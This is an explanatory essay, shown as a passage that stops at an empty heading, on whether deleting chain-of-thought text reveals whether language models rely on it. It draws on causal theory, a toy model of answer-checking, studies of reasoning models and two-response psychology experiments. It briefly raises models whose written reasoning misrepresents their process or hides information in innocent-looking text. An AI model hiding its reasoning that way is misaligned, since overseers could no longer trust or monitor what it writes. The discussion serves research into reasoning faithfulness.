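# Does ablating intermediate reasoning show whether language models use it?

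## What it means for a model to use its reasoning

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models answer many kinds of question more accurately when they write one, and because the text is in ordinary language, people tend to read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test that interpretation by ablation, which here means removing or disabling some or all of the chain of thought to see whether the answer depends on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A model works out the square root of 144, and its working includes the line "144 = 12 × 12". When someone deletes that line, which is a large part of the reasoning, and has the model answer from what remains, the model still answers 12.

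When ablating a line of reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the usual conclusion is that the model did not use the line. Barez and colleagues take the unchanged answer to show that the step had little causal effect. A July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, presented a broader form of this inference to general readers. It described a study by Zhao and colleagues of how much single reasoning steps affect a model's answers, and summarized the result as "Chop half of them out, and a model's performance barely suffers." Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that a lot of the text is not even useful and that "You can actually take it out." The essay then raises a larger doubt about whether chains of thought need to be meaningful or causal at all.

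Whether an unchanged answer supports that doubt depends on how the text could have affected the answer and what purpose the text served.

### How written text can affect an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In each forward pass, the model runs all the text so far, including the question, through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats on the longer text through to the end of the final answer.

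A model can draw on earlier tokens when it generates later ones. Barez and colleagues give an example of a chain of thought that finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the square of the third side is 25 + 144 = 169, so the side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. When the model adds the sides, the 13 is already in the text, so it can copy the number instead of deriving it again.

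This matters most for problems with many dependent steps. A forward pass has a limited number of layers, which limits how many operations can each build on the last. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), where CoT means chain of thought, the blogger nostalgebraist calls the written tokens a bottleneck because the extra sequential computation that a chain of thought makes possible has to go through them. Replacing the words with a row of dots would give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it would not lengthen the sequence of steps, because dots carry no intermediate result. Levy and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), describe a chain of thought as "externalized computational state". On that view, it is more like working notes than an explanation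 written for a reader.

Chains of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2022, as Quanta Magazine recounts, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before answering without being asked. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outside researchers cannot delete sentences from them. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from smaller, open models to the leading commercial ones.

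A model does not necessarily use the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". The question is still in view when the model writes its answer, so the model can still work out whatever it could have worked out from the question alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and the other a shortcut that bypasses it. A chain of thought could agree with the answer every time even if the model took the shortcut.

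A model could easily take the shortcut when asked for the square root of 144. Barez and colleagues suggest that it might recall the fact, run a square-root procedure and match the question to similar ones from its training data, all at the same time. If an experimenter blocks one of these routes, another can take over, which researchers call the Hydra effect. So if deleting a line of reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not have used that line, or it may have used it alongside other routes, any of which was enough to produce the answer.

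### Producing, verifying and justifying

Reasoning can affect an answer without producing it. It can play three distinct roles, and a one-line arithmetic example illustrates each.

- **Producing an answer:** "47 × 36 = 47 × 30 + 47 × 6 = 1,410 + 282 = 1,692." Few people know this product by heart. There is no answer until the partial products are there to add.
- **Verifying a first answer:** "The square root of 144 is 12; check: 12 × 12 = 144, so 12 stands." The first answer is the one that a person or model would give before any deliberation. Verification would change it if the check failed: had the first answer been 14, the line "14 × 14 = 196" would have exposed it.
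- **Justifying an answer:** "36 + 59 = 95, because 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9." Used as a justification, this line gives grounds for 95 and would not change it.

Barez and colleagues recount the real case behind the addition example. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found some features that calculate and others that worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When someone asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. The description is sound arithmetic and would persuade most readers, but it leaves out the lookup.

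Justification is a form of post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the answer is settled, whether or not the model has stated that answer. An answer the model is still checking is not settled, even if the model has had it from the start, because a failed check would overturn it.

The wording of a sentence rarely shows which job it is doing. "144 = 12 × 12" could be the step where a model finds 12, a check of a 12 it already had, or a line added only because the prompt asked for steps. Verification differs from justification in what would have happened if the line had come out differently, which can't be observed in a run where it came out right. A long chain of thought may also do all three jobs in different places, so classifying the whole text as used or unused is too coarse.

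### Dependence and description

Saying that a model "uses" its reasoning can mean that its answer causally depends on the text, or that the text describes the process behind the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates the two and calls the second explanatory faithfulness. It defines "causal" faithfulness as explanatory faithfulness plus the requirement that the model's prediction causally depend on the written reasoning, which only makes sense if the reasoning comes before the prediction. Researchers can also measure explanatory faithfulness for an explanation that a model writes afterwards.

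One of their examples shows that an explanation can describe an influence on a model's answer without itself influencing that answer. They gave Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, a sentence about three people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and asked whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. The model's leading answer was "neutral", with a probability of 75%. Then they inserted one word to describe the horses as "joyous". The probability of "neutral" fell to 4.9%, and the model switched to "contradiction". It explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This is poor logic, since a thin horse can be happy, but the explanation does mention the word that changed the answer. The explanation cannot have caused the prediction, because the model wrote it afterward.

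Siegel and colleagues alter the question rather than the reasoning. They insert a word and measure how far the model's predictions shift by the total variation distance, TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, where P and Q are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer x before and after the insertion. For the joyous horses, the distance is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then test whether the model's explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. Without this comparison, a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, which would mention every influential word without showing which words those were.

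A model can also depend on its reasoning text even if the text doesn't describe how it reaches its answer. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model might come to use words differently from humans, either through gradual drift or because training rewards it for hiding information in innocent-looking text (steganography). Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described a less sinister possibility in an interview with Quanta Magazine. He compared chains of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they help you recall something useful. If he is right, deleting a chain of thought could ruin the answer, even though an observer would learn very little from reading it.

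Mitchell complained in that essay both that the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model and that much of it is dispensable. These complaints need different evidence. Deleting text gives direct evidence about whether the model depends on it, but only indirect evidence about whether it accurately describes what goes on inside the model.

An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks, even for dependence. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, acknowledge this limitation of their own method, which inserts one word at a time. If a question already contains a sufficient reason for an answer, adding a second, equally good one will hardly change the prediction, although the added reason could be just as important to the model as the first.

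Researchers disagree about what faithfulness means. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) notes that some equate it with causal dependence, while others hold that a chain of thought can be faithful without a direct causal link to the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that the text disclose every critical cause. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to counting every omission as unfaithfulness. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many components at once, so putting it into prose must lose something. For interpreting ablations, the most useful definition of faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought represents the process that produced the answer, with dependence treated as a separate property.

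### Why ignoring the text can be right

nostalgebraist presses the separation further. Much of the research, on this account, tests a simple picture in which the question leads to the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone leads to the answer. Experimenters check whether anything outside the text affects the answer, and call the model unfaithful if something does. But the picture is neither necessary nor sufficient for a text that reflects the actual reasoning.

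An explanation can be accurate even if the answer does not depend on it. On an easy question, the model may have done its reasoning within the first forward pass and then reported the result both as an explanation and as an answer. The answer can also depend on the text when the explanation is inaccurate. A model might write "the answer is A because of B" while the phrasing encodes a hidden argument from C. The answer would then depend only on the text, but the stated argument would be a false account of how the model reached it.

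It is also unclear whether a model should follow its written reasoning regardless of what it says. nostalgebraist imagines a psychology experiment in which the experimenter asks which language people in Paris most commonly speak. A machine takes control of the subject's voice and makes it say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then begins a sentence giving the answer and releases control just before the last word. The subject can say "Italian", which is consistent with the earlier statements but false, or "French", which is true but contradicts them. An experimenter testing for dependence on the text would count "French" as unfaithful, but most people would call it the right answer, and the subject would never have made the claim about Italian unprompted.

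Models also make errors that researchers didn't insert. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly gives the third side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. They class this as unfaithful, and the text is indeed an incomplete record of the process, because it doesn't show how the model got from 16 to 13. But the model did better by ignoring its error, since using 16 would have given the wrong perimeter.

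The subject in the Paris argument can say "French" only by already knowing it, though, so the answer really does not depend on the spoken words. The argument shows only that we cannot infer a hidden or dishonest process from this independence. It does not show whether the subject considered the false sentence and rejected it or was not listening, since they could say "French" in either case. It also covers only questions that the model can answer without written reasoning. When a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, nostalgebraist's point about the bottleneck applies, and the model needs the text to reach the answer.

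### The kinds of test

Psychologists use two-response experiments to separate people's first answers from later deliberation. Participants answer quickly under pressure, then answer the same problem again with time to think. The nearest equivalent for models is the truncation test, in which researchers cut off the chain of thought at some point and force the model to answer from what remains. Other researchers delete, alter or regenerate a single step and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes cutting text, which tests whether the model needs its reasoning, from planting an error, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. Both kinds of edit can leave text that the model would be unlikely to write itself, and Barez and colleagues warn that a changed answer may then reflect the oddness of the text rather than the importance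 of the step.

Some researchers instead examine the model's internal activations. They may train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the activations, to find out when the answer is already there. Or they may use steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does. Other researchers give the model a wrong first answer and observe whether its reasoning corrects it. Researchers also vary how much reasoning a model does, from none to a great deal, and compare its answers with those of people who have had less or more time to think.

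## Why removing a check may leave the answer unchanged

When an experimenter removes some reasoning and the answer stays the same, the argument that the model did not use that reasoning is short.

1. The experimenter removed a passage from the chain of thought, and the answer stayed the same.
2. If the model had used the passage, removing it would have changed the answer.
3. Therefore the model did not use the passage.

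The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is an observation that the experimenter can confirm by rerunning the test. Premise 2 is true of only some uses of reasoning.

Removing a passage that a model uses changes the answer when the passage produces something the model cannot get elsewhere. Without the partial products, for example, a model will probably get 47 × 36 wrong. But if the passage checks an answer that is already right, removing it can leave the answer unchanged. Deleting "check: 12 × 12 = 144, so 12 stands" leaves the 12 in place, along with whatever led the model to it.

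Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, distinguish steps that are needed together ("and") from steps that are each enough on their own ("or"). Their example is finding the distance between the centers of the circumscribed and inscribed circles of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. One step computes the circles' radii, R = 65/8 and r = 4, and another puts them into Euler's formula, OI² = R(R − 2r). The answer, √65/8, needs both steps, so corrupting either one should change it. If a further step confirms the result by computing the coordinates of the two centers, either route is enough, and corrupting one may leave the answer unchanged. Zhao and colleagues conclude that testing only whether a step is necessary can label it unfaithful even when it contributed to the answer. Similarly, they argue that a right answer forced halfway through does not show that the model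 did not use the later steps, which may have been a check. Their own measure, the True-Thinking Score, also tests whether a step is sufficient.

### Causes that removal does not reveal

Premise 2 applies an old idea about causes. In 1748 David Hume described a cause as something without which its effect would never have existed, and in 1973 the philosopher David Lewis built a theory on that idea. He said that an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if *e* would not have happened had *c* not happened. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, Lewis held that any event that passes this but-for test is a cause, but that some causes do not pass it.

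A hospital example, simplified from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008), which takes it from the philosopher Ned Hall, shows why removing a check may leave the answer unchanged. Billy is ill, and a doctor cures him with a dose of medicine on Monday. Tuesday's doctor sees from the chart that Billy has had his medicine and gives him nothing. If Monday's doctor had forgotten, Tuesday's doctor would have given the dose, and Billy would still have been well by Wednesday. So whether Billy is well on Wednesday does not depend on Monday's dose, even though that dose cured him.

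Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause brings about the effect and keeps a back-up from acting. In overdetermination, two sufficient causes act together, as they would have if both doctors had given Billy a sufficient dose at the same moment. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, warns that the exact meaning of these terms "tends to remain elusive". But *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that both make a simple but-for test fail, because intervening on any one of the candidate causes leaves the outcome unchanged.

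Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to look for dependence under a contingency, meaning a supposition about the other causes. The hospital case needs four variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. M is whether Monday's doctor treats Billy, S is whether Tuesday's doctor is on duty, T is whether Tuesday's doctor treats him, and W is whether he is well by Wednesday. Two equations connect them:

- T = S and not M
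- W = M or T

If we hold T at its actual value of 0 and set M to 0, Billy is still ill on Wednesday, so Monday's dose was a cause of his recovery. If we instead hold M at its actual value of 1 and set S to 0, Billy is still well, so having Tuesday's doctor on duty did not cause his recovery.

Tuesday's doctor would have mattered if Monday's doctor had forgotten to treat Billy. Halpern and Pearl do not allow us to suppose this when asking what cured Billy, because it interferes with the process that actually cured him. But we should suppose it when deciding whether the hospital needs a doctor on Tuesdays.

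The same equations describe a model that checks its first answer. Let M mean that the first answer is right, S that the model runs a check, T that the check repairs the answer, and W that the final answer is right. When the first answer is right, the check, like Tuesday's doctor, does not cause the final answer to be right. A check that passes leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed a wrong answer to the same question. Deleting a check that passed therefore gives evidence about whether it changed this answer, but almost none about whether it would have changed a wrong one.

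The concession depends partly on how much detail the description of the case includes. If the description omits T and defines W as "M or S", the first answer and the check have identical roles, and Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both as causes. They make this point about a similar case and add that people often disagree about causes because they disagree about which description is better. A second, independent solution to the same problem also differs from a check that only passes or fails. If the model uses both solutions when it writes the answer, the answer is overdetermined, and deleting either solution would leave it unchanged even though both are causes.

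Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes a parallel argument that researchers who disable one component of a neural network at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, which are common in these networks. The Hydra effect is an example of pre-emption. But Mueller grants that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in a network usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. The same may be true of written reasoning, where removing one of two good arguments could lower an answer's probability without changing which answer is most probable.

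### A toy model of a check

How often a working check changes the answer depends heavily on how often the first answer is wrong. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates by how much.

Suppose that the first answer is right with probability p. The check then does one of three things:

- It catches a wrong answer with probability d, and the model replaces that answer.
- The replacement is right with probability r. Otherwise it is a different wrong answer.
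- It spoils a right answer, by wrongly rejecting it, with probability f.

The final answer is right if it started right and survived, or if it started wrong and the check led to a repair. It changes if the check either spoiled it or caught it:

- Final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dr
- Share of answers changed = pf + (1 − p)d

If p = 0.9, d = 0.6, r = 0.8 and f = 0.01, the first answer is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the check makes 9 of those wrong. It catches 60 of the 100 wrong answers, correcting 48 and replacing 12 with different wrong answers. The final answer is right on 939 questions, so the check reduces the number of errors from 100 to 61 while changing only 69 answers. An experimenter who deleted the check from every chain of thought would find the same answer 93.1% of the time, although the model checked every answer.

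With the same check on harder questions, where p = 0.5, the share of unchanged answers falls to 69.5% because there are more errors to catch. Justification is the case where d and f are both zero.

| | Check, p = 0.9 | Check, p = 0.5 | Justification, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 93.9% | 73.5% | 90% |
| Answer unchanged | 93.1% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Answer unchanged, counting only right first answers | 99% | 99% | 100% |
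| Unchanged answers that are right | 95.7% | 71.2% | 90% |

A check raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, which requires (1 − p)dr > pf. With these values of d, r and f, this condition fails once the first answer is right about 98% of the time. So on very easy questions, a competent check can leave nearly every answer unchanged and still slightly lower accuracy.

The model is crude. It assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every error, but a mistake that looked plausible the first time may look plausible again. It also assumes that a language model without the written check would give its first answer. If the language model can do the check without writing it out, deleting the text does not remove the check, and even fewer answers will change.

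### Counting only the right answers

The third row of the table covers an experiment that keeps only questions where the first answer was right. The share of changed answers is then f. The values of d and r no longer matter because there are no wrong first answers to catch, so a check that catches every error gives the same result as one that catches none.

Selecting only questions with right final answers is less drastic but still misleading. In the example with p = 0.9, 939 final answers are right and 48 of those are repairs, so the check changed 5.1% of the answers in the sample. The sample leaves out the 12 failed repairs, the 9 spoiled answers and the 40 errors that the check missed. If the experimenter requires both the first and final answers to be right, and each question has only one right answer, the two answers must be the same.

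Real reasoning models show a pattern similar to the one in the toy model. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every line that stated a candidate answer, and called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Those that corrected a wrong answer mostly made up less than 2% of the total. The reasoning after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

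The 90% figure does not measure how good the checks were. It combines reflections that confirmed a right answer with those that failed to correct a wrong one. It also counts reflections instead of questions, so a model that corrects itself once and then confirms the new answer five times adds one correction and five confirmations. And the models reflected more on the easier problem sets, where there were fewer errors to find.

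Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the later reasoning. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and stopped Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, at that point. The reasoning became 29.9% shorter, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. That may be a good trade for someone paying by the token, but the model made about a fifth fewer errors with its full reasoning. On Math500, the easiest set, stopping early lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the errors. Some of this loss may come from the detector stopping the model at a line that only looked like an answer, before the model had finished producing one.

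In the same study, Kang and colleagues built training data using only chains of thought that ended in the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut these chains at different candidate answers and had the original model finish its response. Fewer than 0.5% of the responses gave an answer different from the candidate at the cut. The researchers take this as evidence that a model reliably keeps an answer once it has settled on one. That seems right for chains like these, but selecting chains that repeatedly confirm a right answer leaves very little for a check to correct. The 0.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often later reasoning corrects a wrong answer.

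### A check can change confidence

A check can also be useful without changing the answer, because passing it is evidence that the answer is right. In the toy model with p = 0.9, confidence in the first answer should be 90% before the check. Of the 931 answers that the check leaves unchanged, 891 are right, so confidence in those answers should rise to 95.7%. With p = 0.5, it should rise from 50% to 71.2%. A justification gives no such increase, because it would have supported a wrong answer just as readily.

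In 2000 Lewis revised his theory to cover effects of this kind, proposing that one event influences another if changing the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. Similarly, an experimenter can record the probability a model assigns to its answer as well as the answer itself. If deleting a check lowers that probability from 0.96 to 0.90, the check has made a difference even though the answer is the same. Zhao and colleagues score steps by the model's confidence in its original answer.

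This helps only if the model's probabilities respond to the content of the check, which needs to be tested. A model might become more confident after any text that sounds like a check, even one with bad arithmetic. Psychologists have a related problem in two-response experiments, where a participant who gives the same answer twice may have examined it carefully in between or not at all.

### When the answer does change

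Conversely, if deleting a passage changes the answer, it doesn't follow that the model was reasoning with what the passage said. The deletion also changes the text's length, format and vocabulary, and any of these differences could change the answer.

Shortening the text gives the model fewer positions at which to compute, whichever words are removed. If a chain of thought breaks off mid-line, the model may continue the line instead of answering, or answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognize. Kang and colleagues reduced these risks by adding the marker that ends the reasoning and letting the model write a normal final response. A number or technical term already in the text can also make a related answer more likely, even if the model follows none of the steps around it.

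Mueller points to a similar problem with internal ablations, where researchers often replace a component's activation with its average. Suppose the activations of two neurons always fall on a circle. Their average is the center of the circle, which the pair never takes in normal use. If the output changes after this replacement, the model may be reacting to a state it has never been in. A chain of thought with its middle missing can be just as unnatural.

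Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations by altering a passage instead of deleting it. Zhao and colleagues add small random amounts to the numbers in a step, which keeps its length, grammar and most of its words. If the answer changes, length is an unlikely explanation. But the model may only have copied a number, since many checks end by restating the answer, as in "so 12 stands". A model could take the 12 from there without using the multiplication before it, in which case the answer would depend on the passage's content but not on its reasoning.

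Chance is another possible cause. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers. If 5% of answers change without any deletion, a change in 6.9% of answers after deletion is weak evidence that the check mattered. The right comparison comes from Lewis's treatment of chancy causes, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause. Experimenters can estimate the chance of an answer with and without the check by running the model many times, or remove this source of variation by always taking the most probable token, as Zhao and colleagues did.

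Removing a check that the model uses can also improve its answers. The toy check changed 69 answers, 9 of which had been right and became wrong. Deleting the check would restore those 9 right answers, which shows that the model used the check.

### What the defender owes

A skeptic can accept all of this and still object that any passage whose removal leaves the answer unchanged might be a check that happened to pass. If it is enough to claim that the passage would have corrected a mistake, then an unchanged answer could never be evidence that the model didn't use its chain of thought, and the same defense would apply to purely decorative text.

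In the toy model, a working check can be hard to tell apart from a justification. With p = 0.9, removing the check changes 6.9% of answers and removing a justification changes none. In a test with 20 questions, there is a 24% chance that removing a working check changes no answers. An experimenter needs 42 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. If the experimenter uses only questions where the first answer was right, the number rises to 299, and every change will be a case where the check had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

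There is also direct evidence that text that reads like a check can have no effect on a model's answer. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the steps before a passage of self-verification and then asked the model for its answer. In one example, the self-verification was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. In another, the model followed the self-verification and got the answer right.

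Kang and colleagues trained two small models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on chains of thought from a stronger model, and found that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. The comparable figure in the toy model, dr, is 48%. The comparison is loose, because a chain of thought can contain many attempts, and each attempt at a question the model never solves counts as another failure. Still, raising the share of training problems that came with a successful correction from none to all did not improve the rate. If checks in other models are this weak, most of what looks like verification is unlikely to change a wrong answer to a right one.

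Anyone who claims that a passage is a check therefore needs to provide evidence, and the claim can be tested. When the first answer is wrong, the passage should change it more often than a second run would by chance, and the changes should lead to right answers more often than to new wrong ones. Deleting the passage should reduce accuracy more where first answers are less reliable. A passage that only justifies the first answer would fail these tests. Getting enough wrong first answers for the tests is difficult, but experimenters can choose harder questions or plant a wrong answer in the model's reasoning.

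## Experiments that limit deliberation in people

Psychologists who study deliberation use problems that mislead most people, which gives them many wrong first answers to work with. The best known is the bat-and-ball problem, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

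On the older view, someone who answers 5 cents first thought of 10 cents, then deliberated and corrected it. This view is part of dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, effortless intuition and slower, effortful deliberation. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) writes that the theory's supporters explained the common mistake by people's tendency to avoid mental effort. Most people accept the intuition, on this account, and only those with enough ability and motivation override it. The supporters applied this explanation to problems where an appealing intuition conflicts with logic, arithmetic or probability. They accepted that intuition can also be correct, as when an adult answers 2 + 2 without deliberating.

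They had some evidence, since people who solve such problems tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and hurrying or distracting people makes them less accurate. But the effect of hurrying is modest. In what De Neys calls one of the largest studies, Lawson, Larrick and Soll found that limiting deliberation lowered average accuracy from 62% to 52% across a wide range of problems. Slow right answers are also ambiguous because, as Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?*, someone could deliberate from the start and reach the right answer without ever having considered the wrong one.

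### Two answers to the same problem

In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook asked participants for the first answer that came to mind, then showed them the same problem again with unlimited time. Participants spent little time on the second answer and hardly ever changed the first. But the experiment relied on the instruction alone to prevent deliberation before the first answer. Some participants may have ignored it, and others may not have known which of their thoughts came first.

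Bago and De Neys added two obstacles to deliberation, a deadline and a memory task. With both in place, a trial runs as follows:

1. The participant sees four dots in a grid of nine squares for two seconds and has to remember where they are.
2. The problem appears line by line. Once the question is on the screen, the participant has three seconds to click on an answer.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
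4. The problem appears again. The participant takes as long as they like over a second answer and rates their confidence again.
5. The participant picks out the dot pattern from four options.

The memory task occupies working memory, which deliberation needs. The deadline was based on a separate test in which 52 people only read the problems and clicked an answer at random, which took just under three seconds on average. A deadline set this way should leave people little time to reason about a problem.

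Bago and De Neys ran four experiments, with 101, 104, 99 and 115 participants. The first used only instructions, the second added the deadline, the third used the memory task without the deadline, and the fourth used both the deadline and the memory task. In the third, participants picked out the dot pattern before the problem appeared again, so their second answer was unconstrained. In the fourth, they still had to remember the dots while giving their second answer, although it was untimed.

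All participants answered two kinds of problem, base-rate problems and syllogisms. In a base-rate problem, they might read that a person drawn from a group of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers is strong. The person is more likely to be an engineer because the group has so many more of them, even though "strong" suggests a boxer. In the syllogisms, participants judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, "roses are flowers" is true but doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water". Half of the problems were controls, in which the intuitive answer was correct.

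### Where right answers come from

Each trial can end in one of four patterns, because each of the two answers can be right or wrong. These are the averages across the four experiments for problems where intuition and logic conflicted:

| First answer, then second | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
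| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

If the older view were correct, nearly all right second answers would follow wrong first answers. The non-correction rate measures how often they did not:

Non-correction rate = right–right ÷ (right–right + wrong–right)

When participants ended with the right answer, they had already given it within a few seconds 74.8% of the time (30.0 ÷ 40.1) on the base-rate problems and 87.6% of the time on the syllogisms. De Neys reports that later two-response studies, including one he published with Bago in 2019, found the same tendency on the bat-and-ball problem.

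With only two options, a participant who guesses will be right half the time. Bago and De Neys reject guessing as an explanation because participants did much better on the control problems, and because each person tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next. On the controls, about 8% of first answers were wrong for base rates and about 23% for syllogisms. If participants guessed equally often on the conflict problems, lucky guesses could account for up to roughly 8 of the 33 percentage points of correct first answers on base rates, and up to roughly 23 of the 46 on syllogisms.

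Guessing correctly is much harder when participants have to supply the answer themselves. *Intuitive Insight* (Beucler and De Neys) used a word-association test in which participants see three words and type a fourth that forms a compound with each. For "river", "note" and "account", the answer is "bank". There were two experiments with 100 people each. Participants had eight seconds for the first answer in the first experiment, and six seconds and a harder dot pattern in the second. In both, about half of the first answers were right (48.3% and 49.8%), as were about two-thirds of the second answers (65.2% and 66.7%). The average non-correction rates were 72.7% and 71.4%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between puzzles gave somewhat lower estimates of 66% and 63%.

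The rate fell sharply on harder puzzles. On the hardest tenth, it was 29.9% in the first experiment and 33.9% in the second, so most of the people who solved those puzzles had started with a wrong answer. One thing that made a puzzle easier was a solution close in meaning to the clues, as "fire" is to "extinguisher", "truck" and "camp". The solution to "baby", "spring" and "cap" is "shower", which is more distant. When the solution was close in meaning, participants were more likely to be right both times, but closeness was unrelated to how often they replaced a wrong first answer with the right one.

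The non-correction rate does not by itself measure how well deliberation corrects mistakes, because it leaves out everyone who ended up wrong, which on the base-rate problems was most people. If deliberation never corrected a mistake, the rate would be 100%. A more direct measure is the share of wrong first answers that participants corrected, which was about 15% on the base-rate problems and 11% on the syllogisms. They also changed 10% and 8% of their right first answers to wrong ones. In the word puzzles, about half of the first answers were wrong and accuracy rose by 17 points, so participants must have corrected at least a third or so of their mistakes. Yet the non-correction rate was about as high there as on the base-rate problems, because more of the first answers were right.

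### What deliberation does when the answer stays the same

Participants kept their first answer on 87% of the base-rate problems and 90% of the syllogisms. During the second stage, they may have verified the answer, become more confident in it, found a justification for it, or simply clicked on it again.

When participants in Bago and De Neys's experiments kept their first answer, they were very confident both times and gave the second answer relatively quickly. When they changed it, they had been less confident from the start and took longer over the second answer. This fits the idea that people think longer about answers they doubt. It is not evidence that they had verified the answers they kept, because they were very confident in both the right and the wrong ones, and a good check should have lowered their confidence in the wrong ones.

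People can also notice a problem with an answer and keep it anyway. De Neys reviews studies in which people who gave the wrong, intuitive answer to a conflict problem took longer and felt less sure than they did on a matching control problem. Several experimenters found this even with a deadline or a memory task, although others did not. In the word puzzles, participants were less confident in wrong first answers than in right ones. Beucler and De Neys suggest this is because a wrong word doesn't form a compound with all three clues. If so, participants were doing a simple check in the first few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and limiting deliberation did not remove it.

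Two-response experiments can therefore show that people had the right answer before they had much chance to deliberate, and how often they correct a wrong answer when given more time. They cannot show whether someone who gave the same right answer twice checked it in between.

The evidence about justification is better, because experimenters can ask people to explain their answers. *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, by Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues, reports three studies with 300 participants in total, using the bat-and-ball problem, base-rate problems and choices between risky options. Participants answered some problems under time constraints and others freely, and explained each answer right after giving it, without a time limit. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it referred to the relevant logical principle. In two of the three tasks, participants explained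 their correct answers better when they had been free to deliberate before answering.

Beauvais and colleagues conclude that deliberation helps people find reasons for sound intuitions and makes those intuitions clearer to them. Alternatively, hurried right answers may include more lucky guesses, which people would struggle to explain however long they had. Comparing explanations only for problems that a person gets right both when hurried and when given time would reduce this difficulty but not remove it.

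In 2011, cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments others produce. On this view, reasoning has served its purpose when someone thinks for a minute and returns with the same answer and a reason for it. Correction would come mostly from other people, who are less attached to the answer and more interested in finding its faults. The experiments above cannot test this part of the view because participants worked alone. Better explanations after deliberation fit Mercier and Sperber's account, but they fit equally well if people wanted the reasons for themselves.

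### When people start and stop deliberating

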